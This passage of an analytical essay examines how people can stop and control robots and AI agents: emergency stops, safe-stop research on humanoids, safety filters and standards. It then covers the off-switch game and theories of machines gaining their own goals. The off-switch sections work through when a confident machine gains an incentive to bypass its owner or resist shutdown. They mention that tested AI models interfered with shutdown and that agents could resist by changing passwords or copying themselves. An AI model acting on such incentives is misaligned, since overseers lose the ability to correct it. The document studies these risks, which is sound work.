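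The result is also weaker evidence of lost control than it looks, because six of the nine robots were at A2, where a person still authorises or supervises the action. Only 3 of the 16 robots reached A3, compared with 5 of the 77 other systems, and chance could easily explain that difference (p ≈ 0.14 on the same test). None of the robots had come into sustained use. The four systems that had were all at A1 and left the action to people.

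### Delegating movements and delegating goals

One of the A2 robots was a telepresence robot, which lets a carer or clinician look around a patient's home remotely. The user chooses the destination, and the robot finds its own way there. Yang and colleagues divide the work similarly. A person can tell a robot to find the coffee, walk to it and grab it, while the controller handles gait and balance. Olsen and Goodrich said explicitly that they wanted "effective servants", not robots that did whatever they liked.

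Speed therefore gives a robot more operational autonomy without giving it goals of its own, but its decisions can still harm people in its way. In Rachman and colleagues' imagined care home, the robot compares possible outcomes and picks the safest plan in a fraction of a second. When the resident steps into the corridor, the robot may have to choose between bumping into her and stopping so sharply that it spills hot coffee on someone else, without time to ask a person which is worse.

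Engineers have to make such choices beforehand, by deciding how the robot should weigh a burn against a fall. If the robot learned that balance from examples, they may not know exactly how it weighs the two. They can also limit its speed, keep it out of crowded corridors and test it. These measures give people real control over how the robot handles kinds of situation, rather than each individual case, and that control is weakest in situations nobody foresaw.

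Software agents, too, act faster than people can review their actions. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, describes a program that collects seminar details, writes the announcements and emails them every week without human supervision. Such programs already existed when he wrote. An agent with a long enough mailing list could send thousands of messages before anyone read the first.

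A company can hold every message or payment from an AI system until someone approves it. This only delays the work, although many companies will not want even that. A robot in mid-stride cannot wait for someone to approve its next step, so people have to delegate its movements, whereas they delegate to software to save money or time.

Robots and software agents can usually wait for a person to check larger decisions, such as whether to enter a bedroom or hand over a pill. If people stop checking those decisions, it is probably because one supervisor has too many machines to look after. A ban on giving AI systems bodies would not help where the machines are software agents.

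## Stopping a machine that moves

A supervisor who misses a robot's mistake can still stop the robot if she is willing to, gets to it in time and does no harm by stopping it. Stopping most machines does no harm, but one that balances on two legs may fall on someone when the power goes off.

### What an emergency stop does

Many robots have a big red button within easy reach. On a robot bolted to the factory floor, pressing it cuts the power and ends all motion, as Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains. That is the simplest of three kinds of stop in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

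- Category 0: the power goes off at once.
- Category 1: the motors use power to bring the machine to rest, and then the power goes off.
- Category 2: the motors bring the machine to rest, and the power stays on.

An arm swinging a car door might use category 1, so that it slows down along its path and keeps its grip. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, explains that the standard generally requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, but allows an exception if keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the machine is monitored to ensure it stays still.

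The preference for cutting power makes sense for control because a motor without current cannot drive an arm, whatever the software is doing. The red button therefore works even when the machine has misunderstood its instructions, has a fault or is ignoring commands.

### Why a humanoid needs power to stop safely

A robot arm on a heavy base stays upright without power, but a humanoid has to keep correcting its balance and may fall over when it loses power. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, calls the first kind of machine statically stable and the second dynamically stable, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

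Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the safety engineer Michele Silva warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". The manufacturers say they know of no deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids, but few of these robots have worked close to people yet.

Engineers therefore try to stop a humanoid without cutting its power. In a study by Carnegie Mellon and Siemens, the stop command made the robot stand still with its arms at its sides. Staff could then attach a harness and switch it off. This can also be unsafe, because the robot may be on a slippery floor, holding something, or standing so close to a person that lowering its arms would hit them.

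In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when such a stop would work. They had a Unitree G1 humanoid take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it across the room and put it down. They then replayed moments from these runs in simulation, triggered the stop at each one, and checked whether the robot reached its standing pose without falling or hitting anything. The stop failed at about 35% of the sampled moments. Stopping the robot was mostly safe while it was walking, but dangerous while it was picking up or putting down the object. In those cases, its legs typically stayed in place while its upper body hit something.

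They trained a neural network on these results to warn an operator when a stop would be unsafe. In runs of the real robot not used in training, it recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments but only 70.0% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that a stricter setting, which catches more than 99% of unsafe moments, would meet a recognised industrial grade of reliability. But that detection rate comes from simulation, and at that setting the network raised false alarms at 38% of the safe moments. In another simulated test, a floor with more grip cut its detection of unsafe moments from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped over its own feet as it braked.

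In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) let the robot decide how to stop. When the stop command arrives, two networks estimate whether the robot can still stop on its feet. If either estimate is too low, the robot stops trying to stand and lets its joints give way against resistance to soften its fall. In simulation, the stopping routine kept a G1 humanoid upright in 96.4% of 179,650 trials, though it was much less reliable at speeds of 2 to 3 metres a second.

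They also tried five movements on a real G1, 30 times each. During the hardest movement, 28 of the 30 attempts to stop the robot on its feet failed. Three of the other movements had one to three failures each. The results for the second-hardest are unclear, because the paper reports one failure in 30 in one place and a 50% failure rate in another. The hardware results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had not recorded the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the same two estimates they were testing.

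Long and colleagues acknowledge that it may sometimes be better not to stop at once. A robot in the middle of a jump, for example, may do best to land first. Pressing the stop button on such a robot starts a program that chooses when and how to stop safely. That program also needs working sensors, motors and a battery, any of which may have caused the emergency. *Physical AI* describes one precaution, a ranked list of fallbacks from which the robot picks one that does not depend on the part that failed. Neura Robotics, a German company, says that its 80-kilogram humanoid will try to regain its balance if a knee stops responding and, if it can't, will collapse onto itself to reduce the risk to people nearby.

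### The robot that staff had to pin down

In August 2026, a humanoid robot fell onto its back during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and began thrashing its arms and legs. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* reports that its remote-control connection had apparently failed and that several engineers struggled to restrain it and turn it off. Mala Bhargava, a technology columnist for Mint, writes that they had to pin it down to turn it off. The accounts rely heavily on a video that spread online. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* says the reports indicate a technical malfunction and do not suggest the robot was acting independently.

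This robot was already on the floor, so cutting its power could not have made it fall. But the engineers apparently had no quick way to cut the power without getting past its moving limbs. Bhargava wants every household robot to have a hardware switch that cuts power to its movement and does not depend on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's compliance. Such a switch would probably have helped in Beijing. If someone had pressed it while the robot was standing, though, the robot could have fallen on someone nearby. A household humanoid probably needs a controlled stop for use while it is standing, and a power cut that people can trigger from a distance if the controlled stop fails.

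### Stopping distance and speed limits

Even when a stop works, it takes time. A robot moving at speed v keeps going during the delay t before it starts to brake, and then slows down at a rate a. The distance it travels is:

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose the delay is 0.6 seconds, including the time a person takes to notice the danger and press the button, and the robot then brakes at 3 metres per second squared.

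| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.04 m | 0.34 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.90 m | 0.38 m | 1.28 m |
| 3.0 m/s | 1.80 m | 1.50 m | 3.30 m |

At a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, most of a robot's stopping distance comes from the delay before it starts to brake. If its own sensors triggered the stop after 0.1 seconds, the robot would travel only 0.53 metres before stopping. This would leave the timing of the stop to the robot, but few people would object.

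A wheeled robot can brake by gripping the floor, whereas a humanoid also has to avoid toppling forwards. In a model that treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, a humanoid with its centre of mass one metre up must plant a foot about 30 centimetres ahead of that point to slow at 3 metres per second squared. If there is no room for the step, it will travel further or fall. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, describes a Chinese robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell onto its back and gave off sparks.

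Engineers can also make a robot slow down before anyone needs to stop it. A safety filter is a program that checks each movement command before it reaches the motors and changes any that would break a rule. One common rule limits the speed of approach according to distance:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here h is the distance between the robot and a person, minus a minimum that the engineers set, and dh/dt is the rate at which h changes. The constant α determines how quickly the robot may close the remaining distance.

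If the minimum distance is half a metre and α is 1 per second, a robot two metres from a person has an h of 1.5 metres and may approach at up to 1.5 metres a second. At one metre, the limit is 0.5 metres a second, and at 60 centimetres it is 0.1. At half a metre, the robot must not approach at all. If the planner commands 1.5 metres a second when the person is one metre away, the filter reduces the command to 0.5. In theory, the robot can approach the minimum distance but never cross it.

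The person may be moving too. If she walks towards the robot at one metre a second when h is 0.5, the gap closes too fast even if the robot stands still, so the filter must make it back away at half a metre a second. If there is a wall behind it, the robot can't obey the rule. *Physical AI* notes that a robot still has to respond safely when the filter finds no command that the rule allows.

The constant α has to suit the robot's brakes. With α at 3, the robot could keep moving at 1.5 metres a second until h was half a metre, but would then have to slow at 4.5 metres per second squared, and it can manage only 3. The filter also depends on what the robot detects. If the robot is approaching a person at 1.5 metres a second and its measurement of her position is 0.6 seconds old, she is 0.9 metres closer than it has calculated. If its cameras miss her, the filter does not protect her.

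A larger limitation is that the rule only restricts distance. A robot could walk slowly up to a care-home resident, stop at the permitted distance and gently hold out another patient's pills, and every movement would pass the filter. Some useful tasks, such as lifting a patient out of bed, also require contact, so engineers have to relax the rule when a strong machine is touching a frail person. They can limit the machine's force instead, but that wouldn't prevent it from handing over the wrong pills either.

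Within these limits, a filter lets people restrict a moving robot without needing its main model to understand or agree with the restriction.

### Standards for humanoid safety

There is not yet an international safety standard specifically for balancing robots. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these machines, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

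The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for legged, wheeled and other industrial robots that have to balance actively. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so experts are still reviewing the text. According to ZDNet Korea, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved, and Franklin expects publication in about May 2028, which she considers fast for a standard. The draft covers only industrial environments, so it would not apply to robots in homes.

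China has moved faster. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the country's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. With the delay and braking assumed above, a robot at that speed would stop in 34 centimetres. Many of the other requirements concern competence. For example, a robot must be able to walk steadily on flat ground at one metre a second or more, and it must succeed in at least 90% of its attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm.

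*Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) describes another new international standard for testing how well legged robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot could do well on such tests and still have no safe way to stop when somebody steps in front of it.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. This lag matters more as manufacturers remove the safety cages around robots. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without cages within 18 months, before or around the time ISO publishes its standard. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit as saying that humanoid companies are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in building systems to learn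 from failures. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. Franklin argues that they work anyway, because customers and regulators ask for certification. A buyer who wants a certified balancing robot before 2028 will have to accept one certified to standards written for other machines.

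### Whether a machine would let people switch it off

Physics and faults can make a machine hard to stop. A machine that pursues a goal might also have a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

In "The Off-Switch Game", a robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person it works for, but it does not know U. It can act at once without asking her, which is worth the average of U over all the values it thinks possible, written E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait. She knows U, so she lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value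 of acting or switching off, because she keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw away some papers. It assigns an 80% chance that they are rubbish and a 20% chance that the owner needs them. Throwing them away is worth +10 if they are rubbish and −20 if the owner needs them. Acting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, while waiting for the owner to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does better by its own standards if it leaves the decision to the owner.

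If the robot is certain that the papers are rubbish, waiting has no advantage, because acting and waiting are both worth 10. Any chance that she will stop the robot by mistake then makes waiting worse than acting.

Human error matters even when the robot is uncertain. If the owner has the same probability e of deciding wrongly whether or not the papers are rubbish, waiting is worth 8 − 12e. That beats acting only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, waiting is better only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. A confident machine will therefore have a reason to bypass even a fairly reliable owner, and if its confidence is misplaced, she will be unable to correct it when she most needs to.

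A robot is sometimes right to bypass a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their off-switch result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot doubt everything, because a robot that doubts more than the evidence justifies is less useful.

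The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person. If it could learn about the papers from her diary, it might disable the switch, read the diary and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the person doesn't know everything the robot knows, the robot may do better by sometimes bypassing her, even if she is perfectly rational.

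In their example, an AI assistant has code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. Old code is worth +3 on the old system but −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth +5 on the new system but −5 on the old one, which it crashes. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to agree only if she has the new system, and the average result is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. The best policy for both of them therefore has the assistant make some decisions without asking her.

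A robot can get such private information through its cameras, since it may have been in the house all day while its owner was at work. But a software agent that has read ten thousand emails also knows things its user does not.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more basic objection. The original result assumes a machine that is already trying to serve the person's interests, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. The paper instead proposes a way to alter any goal so that a machine pursuing it would accept shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims that a small set of values is enough to guarantee this in a version of the game. These are mathematical results, and it is much less clear how to build such goals or values into a large network that learns its behaviour from data. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that rewarding deference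 during training may make that deference stable, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that no result has yet settled whether he is right.

The game counts switching off as worth 0, which is wrong for a humanoid on a staircase. If a fall counts as −5, waiting in the example of throwing away papers is worth 8 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, still more than the 4 for acting. If a fall counts as −20, as bad as throwing away papers the owner needs, waiting is worth only 4 and the robot gains nothing by it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such cases by requiring a machine to accept shutdown in specified circumstances, since different behaviour may be desirable in different ones. But somebody has to judge whether those circumstances hold, and on a staircase the robot may be the only one with time to do so. The owner might struggle to tell whether a robot that delayed a stop was avoiding a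 fall or avoiding being switched off.

Except for the harm a fall could do, this reasoning also applies to machines without bodies. A software agent that was certain about its goal would have the same reason to bypass people. A body changes how a machine could resist. A robot could hold a door shut or keep out of reach, while a software agent could change a password or copy itself to another server. In tests, some AI models without bodies have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

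### One object in one place

Being in only one place also makes a robot easier to stop. People can lock it in a room, put a fence around it or unplug its charger and wait for the battery to run down. Two adults could carry the 30-kilogram NEO out of the house. Mint reports that robots made by the American company Agility already work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

Software is harder to contain in this respect. Someone who deletes a dangerous program from one server may not know whether there are copies on others, and each copy can do everything the original could. A robot can't send a copy of its body over the internet, so someone has to build another one.

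This is a good reply to the claim that a body always makes an AI system harder to stop, but it works best for robots that can work behind a fence. A care robot has to be within reach of the people it might fall on. The advantage also shrinks as the number of robots grows. According to Mint, analysts at Morgan Stanley expect a billion humanoids by 2050, and people could not quickly lock up or unplug that many one at a time.

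Where the model that controls the robot runs also matters. If it runs entirely on the robot's own computer, cutting the robot's power stops both the model and the body. If it runs on a distant server, cutting the power stops only the body, and the model can still operate another robot or act as a software agent. One faulty update on the server could also affect a thousand robots at once.

If the model runs remotely, people can also stop the robot by cutting the connection, and a company could halt a whole fleet from the server. This is safe only if every robot can come to rest by itself. *Physical AI* says that a robot needs a safe way to wait when delays use up its safety margin, and the same applies when the connection fails completely. The robot's onboard controller should treat the loss of contact as a command to stop, and have enough sensing and power to carry it out.

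People probably have the most control over a robot when a remote planner decides what it does and a simple onboard controller handles balance and stopping. Cutting the connection would then stop the planner from directing the robot without making it fall. If the robot runs its whole model on board, its owner can still cut the power, but she first needs some other way to bring it safely to rest.

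## Whether a body with needs would give a machine its own goals

A robot would be harder to shut off if it acted to keep its power on. Animals spend much of their lives getting food, warmth and safety without being told to. Some theorists think that a machine with similar needs would start to act for itself. If they are right, a body could turn operational autonomy into goal autonomy, and robots built to cope on their own would no longer serve the people who wanted them.

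### Riegler's paradox

Alexander Riegler makes the fullest case for this in *The paradox of autonomy*. A robot in someone's home needs more autonomy than one on an assembly line because it has to deal with people, who are less predictable than objects. Riegler thinks that engineers, responding to what customers want, will keep adding autonomy until the robot no longer takes instructions.

Riegler observes that designers think about a machine's output. A robotic lawn mower should cut the grass, and a navigation system should find the shortest route. The mower may choose which strip to mow first, but this is only operational autonomy. He thinks this may not be enough in complicated surroundings, where the original goal can become vague, out of date or worse than some alternative. Engineers will then want machines that develop their own rules of behaviour.

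An animal acts to control what it senses. A thirsty dog drinks until it stops feeling thirsty, whether from a puddle or a bowl. This keeps the water in its body within the limits it needs to survive, which is an example of homeostasis. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, called quantities such as water, glucose and body temperature "essential variables".

Riegler compares this to a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the temperature falls below a reference value and off when the room is warm enough. An animal has many such feedback loops, stacked so that each level sets the reference value for the one below. The dog's thirst loop might set a target for a loop that steers it towards water, which then sets targets for its legs.

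An observer sees what the dog does but not the inputs it is controlling, and it is very hard to work out those inputs from the dog's behavior. Riegler imagines a box with four possible inputs, four internal states and four outputs. There are 16 combinations of input and internal state, and each could produce any of the four outputs, so the box could be wired in 4^16, or about four billion, ways. People cope by pretending that such systems are simpler than they are and that the same command will always have the same result.

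Riegler thinks this pretence will fail with a machine that is organised like an animal. An instruction would be one more disturbance from outside, and the machine would respond in whatever way kept its own variables in bounds. He quotes the biologist Humberto Maturana's claim that instructions to such systems "will only trigger changes in them", and the system determines what those changes are. Riegler notes that Sony's robot dog AIBO understood dozens of voice commands but did not necessarily obey them. That was acceptable in a toy, but a care home could not use a robot that might not obey "bring the pills". The paradox is that the autonomy that would let a service robot cope with people would also stop it from serving them reliably.

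The argument fails for a thermostat, which controls its input exactly as Riegler says an animal does, yet is easily controlled by people turning the dial. Controlling its input puts a machine beyond human control only if people cannot change its highest-level reference value. Evolution set that value in the dog, but an engineer can set it in a robot.

People may still be able to control a system even if their instructions only trigger changes in it. Pressing a light switch also only triggers a change, which the wiring determines, but people control the lamp because they know how it is wired. Riegler's four billion wirings are a problem for someone who has only a record of the box's behaviour, whereas an engineer can open the box. Opening it helps less when it contains a large neural network, like the one in π0.7, because nobody can read a robot's next move from the network's parameters. Engineers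 can still test the network and retrain it.

### Horses, zebras and robots

Riegler considers a way out of the paradox. People have lived with autonomous and partly unpredictable animals for thousands of years and have turned some of them into servants. For example, they domesticated wild horses to carry riders.

However, this has usually failed. Riegler cites the scientist Jared Diamond's figure that people domesticated only 14 of 148 mammal species, or about 9%. To be domesticated, a species had to be cheap to feed, grow and reproduce quickly, breed in captivity, have a pleasant temper, not panic easily, and live in a hierarchy that a human could lead. Zebras were too bad-tempered, and gazelles panicked too easily. Riegler even denies that cats are domesticated, because they don't obey commands.

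He suggests that some of the conditions have equivalents in robots. A pleasant temper might correspond to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting people first, and not panicking might correspond to a reliable way to choose actions when something unexpected happens. But he warns that mammals share much of their DNA with us and robots share none, so robots may fail all six conditions, or need to meet different ones that engineers cannot satisfy.

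The 9% figure is weak evidence about robots, because people design robots, whereas the zebra's temperament evolved before anyone wanted to ride one. A company whose prototype harms customers can scrap the design and try again, which herders could not do with a species. Robots also don't need to breed in captivity, since factories make them.

Domestication also counts against Riegler's main claim. A horse still has all its bodily needs, and its owner controls it partly by supplying its food. Needs can therefore make a creature easier to control, as long as somebody else meets them. The owner loses this means of control if the horse can find its own grass, as a robot's owner would if the robot could find its own electricity.

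### Why enactivists think meaning requires a precarious life

Riegler says little about how a machine would come to have needs that matter to it. Enactivists, a school of cognitive scientists and philosophers, have a detailed answer. They hold that things in the world have meaning for an organism because it has to keep itself alive and could fail to.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, apply this to robots like those Brooks built. These robots sense and move in a continuous loop, which many researchers thought would give meaning to what the robots sensed. Froese and Ziemke think the loop is necessary but not sufficient. Brooks's robot Herbert, for example, collected soda cans but lost nothing if it came back without one, so the cans mattered only to Brooks.

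Froese and Ziemke say two things are missing, and Guckelsberger and Salge quote both as design principles in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* The first is constitutive autonomy, which means the system must be able to generate its own identity. The second is adaptivity, which means it must regulate how it interacts with its surroundings in relation to a limit beyond which it could not survive.

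In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) explain that a system generates its own identity if its processes form a closed network, in which each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. For example, a cell's metabolism makes the materials for its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that metabolism needs. If either process stops, the other fails and the cell falls apart. Enactivists call such a system precarious. A robot is different because its camera is still a camera after somebody removes its motors.

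Adaptivity means the system turns back before it reaches the limit. A bacterium swims towards sugar before it starves, and away from poisons before they kill it. Kiverstein and colleagues say the sugar is good for the bacterium because of how the bacterium is organised, whether or not anyone is watching.

On this account, designers could not install such goals directly. If an engineer programmed a robot to keep its battery above 20%, the limit would come from her and would violate the first principle. Guckelsberger and Salge explain that she could instead set up conditions in which a self-maintaining system might form. That system would then have its own standard of what was good for it. Some researchers hope that such a vulnerable machine would care about people, but the two principles do not require its standard to match ours.

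Enactivism therefore supports part of Riegler's conclusion, but it implies that today's robots are far from posing this danger. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger because its manufacturer programmed it to. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have found it difficult to build artificial agents that physically produce and maintain themselves.

One proposed alternative to giving robots a metabolism is to have them form self-sustaining habits. Smoking is a habit of this kind, because each cigarette strengthens the pattern that leads to the next, even though smoking harms the smoker. A robot with such habits would treat situations as good or bad according to whether they allowed its habits to continue. If that worked, a machine might acquire standards of its own without anything like a metabolism.

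Kiverstein and colleagues hope to describe such robots with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory according to which organisms act to stay in states they can survive in. But researchers have also applied the theory to a pair of swinging pendulums, so a system can fit it without having any goals. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore look for systems that also choose between future courses of action. In most models so far, however, the modellers specified in advance which actions the system could consider. As far as the group knew in 2022, nobody had built the formal models its proposal needs.

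A habit could still make a robot harder to direct. A care-home robot that had patrolled the same corridor every night for a year might resume its patrol after staff sent it elsewhere. Most engineers would call this a fault and retrain the robot. To show that the patrol was a goal, an enactivist would need evidence that the robot acted to protect the habit, for example by finding another way into the corridor after someone locked the door.

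### Hossaini's simple but dangerous machines

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, the engineer Ali Hossaini (2025) argues that agency, by which he means the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions, is what would make a machine dangerous. He thinks people who fear superintelligence are watching for the wrong thing, because intelligence does not by itself motivate behaviour. In his account, evolution produced agency long before it produced intelligence.

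Hossaini compares bacteria with viruses. Both carry genetic information, but a virus does nothing outside a living cell, while a bacterium takes in energy and uses it to maintain and reproduce itself. He uses the biologist Stuart Kauffman's definition of an autonomous agent as something that can reproduce, capture energy and use it to do work. Current AI systems don't meet this definition, because they work towards goals that people have assigned.

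Simple systems can do difficult things. Hossaini cites a network of four artificial neurons, modelled on bees, that could handle number tasks by moving in a way that simplified what it saw, and a crude robot from 1998 whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. If a machine like that robot could make its own replacements, he argues, it could spread like smallpox or zebra mussels and do widespread harm without being intelligent. He wants engineering standards to limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their surroundings.

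Hossaini is right that a dangerous thing need not be clever, as bacteria show. But he uses the word "autocatalytic" both for machines that fuel themselves and for machines that make their own replacements, two abilities that differ greatly in difficulty and danger. A solar-powered lawn mower takes energy directly from its surroundings, but if every one of them stopped obeying its owner, they still wouldn't multiply, which is what makes zebra mussels a problem.

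Reproducing is also much harder for a robot than for a bacterium, which can build a copy of itself out of sugar and a few other chemicals. The 1998 robot would have needed motors, sensors and computer chips to copy itself. A machine that could make all of those might not need to be very intelligent, but it would need a lot of industry around it.

### A robot that needs to recharge

Engineers can already give a robot something resembling a need. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that its designers have told it how to calculate. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward depends on an internal quantity such as battery charge. The designer chooses a set point, and the robot earns reward for moving closer to it:

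reward = |s − b| − |s − a|

Here s is the set point, b is the charge before the action and a is the charge after it.

Suppose the set point is 70% and the robot has 40% charge. Charging to 70% cuts its distance from the set point from 30 to 0, so the reward is 30. Its owner orders it to carry the laundry upstairs, which would drain the battery to 30%. That would increase the distance from 30 to 40, so the reward would be −10. If obeying the order also earns the robot w, and it can do only one of the two things, it obeys only if w − 10 is more than 30, which means w must be more than 40.

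This looks like Riegler's paradox on a small scale. If the order is worth 30, the robot refuses it at 40% charge. At 60% charge, charging would gain it only 10, so it would obey any order worth more than 20, including this one. Whether the robot obeys the order therefore depends on its charge, which the owner may not know.

But much of the conflict disappears if the robot can look ahead. It could carry the laundry first and charge afterwards. It would lose 10 and then gain 40, for a total of 30, the same as charging at once, plus w for obeying. If it gives later rewards full weight, it will obey any order worth more than 0. If rewards one step later count for only half, obeying first is worth w − 10 + 20, which beats the 30 from charging at once only if w is more than 20.

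A patient robot would still have a reason to refuse an order that would leave it unable to recharge. If its owner sent it into a flooded cellar where its battery would run down to 0%, it would lose 40 instead of gaining 30, so the order would have to be worth more than 70 for the robot to obey. An animal faces the same kind of choice when it risks its life.

The difference is that the designer sets the robot's numbers. If she made every order worth 1,000, the robot would go into the cellar. She could also move the set point to 30%. At 40% charge, the robot would then lose 30 by charging to 70% and gain 10 by letting its battery drain to 30%, so it would carry the laundry even if the order were worth nothing.

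Evolution could not have produced an animal that was rewarded for starving, because such an animal would have died without offspring. The robot's set point matches the charge it needs only because the designer chose it to, so the robot's "need" is an assigned goal like any other.

### How people could lose control of the numbers

Ordinary learning would not change this. The robot might learn to stay near its charger, or to block other robots that approached it. These behaviors would annoy its owner and might even be dangerous, but they would be means to a reward that the designer had chosen and could change.

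A trained network may, however, pursue something slightly different from what its designer rewarded. If the charger was always in the kitchen during training, the network might learn to head for the kitchen when its battery ran low, even after the owner moved the charger to the hall. Nobody chose that goal, and correcting the reward formula would have no effect until somebody retrained the network. But this is a training mistake, and it can happen just as easily in a system without bodily needs.

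The designer could also let the program adjust the numbers itself, but it would need a standard for judging which adjustments were improvements. If that standard was owners' satisfaction, the goal would still be the designer's, just one level higher in the stack of thermostats. The same would be true of any other standard she wrote.

Natural selection could shape how much robots value orders without anyone writing a standard. Suppose that robots could build copies of themselves, and that each copy had small random changes in the value it gave to orders. Robots that valued orders highly would sometimes run out of power in cellars before they had made any copies. If robots that valued orders less made 10% more copies than the others in each generation, and began as 1% of the population, they would be more than half of it after 50 generations, since 1.1^50 is about 117. Most robots would then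 give orders a value that no one had chosen, and that had arisen in much the same way as an animal's needs.

As long as people decide which robots to copy, selection mostly works against robots having their own goals. A company makes more of the models that customers buy, and customers are unlikely to buy a robot that refuses to do chores. This is like domestication, except that people can also edit the robots directly. Selection could make a robot's needs its own only if robots reproduced without people choosing which ones to copy. So Hossaini is right to worry about reproduction, but the ability to gather energy matters much less.

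Selection of this kind does not strictly require a body. Programs can copy themselves far more easily than robots can, which is why Hossaini worries about computer viruses. He says that viruses do not mutate spontaneously, as far as anyone knows, but that if they did, they could become dangerously unpredictable even without intelligence.

### Jaeger's objection that programs cannot have goals of their own

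Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no program of the present kind could acquire its own goals, even in a robot. He agrees with the enactivists that goals originate in self-maintenance. A living cell makes its own parts, and its first goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep making them. A program gets its instructions, data and objectives from people, so Jaeger says it acts on somebody's behalf however independently it operates.

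He does not think a robot body would help, because computers keep software separate from hardware so that the same machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its genes code for enzymes that help read and copy those genes. A robot's software did not produce the robot's motors and does not depend on them to exist. It also uses no energy to persist, since people can store, delete and reload it without affecting how well it works.

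To overcome this, Jaeger says, a program would have to generate its own hardware to suit its own goals. That would take an architecture nobody yet knows how to design, a kind of computing that does not separate software from hardware, and materials much more adaptable than today's. He grants that a computer can simulate a system that produces itself, but he doubts that the simulation would be alive or have everything a living system has. If anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

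This is a convincing description of the recharging robot. Changing one number could make the robot seek an empty battery, so it does not have a need in the sense that a living cell does.

It is less convincing as a reason not to worry about control, because people may lose the ability to change a goal that originally came from them. In the imaginary population of copying robots, how much the robots valued orders descended from a number that an engineer typed, but after 50 generations the engineer might have no way to change it. Jaeger might say that these robots only mimicked an organism's concern for its survival. But a robot that held a door shut against its owner would keep her out whether or not its concern was real.

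Some of Jaeger's predictions about ability have also held up poorly. He wrote that algorithms could not compete with people at tasks that require common sense or are poorly defined. Figure's household robots have since had some success at tidying unfamiliar homes, which is a poorly defined task. People are still much better at it, but Jaeger thought the difficulty was fundamental and that better methods and more data would not solve it.

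Others who start from the same biology don't accept that only living things can be autonomous. Tomczyk (2025), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that Francisco Varela, who developed the theory of self-producing systems with Maturana, extended it to systems that are not biologically alive. She takes three conditions for agency from later enactivists: the system must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms. Her examples are groups of people and people combined with devices, which she thinks can meet these conditions even though neither is alive as a whole.

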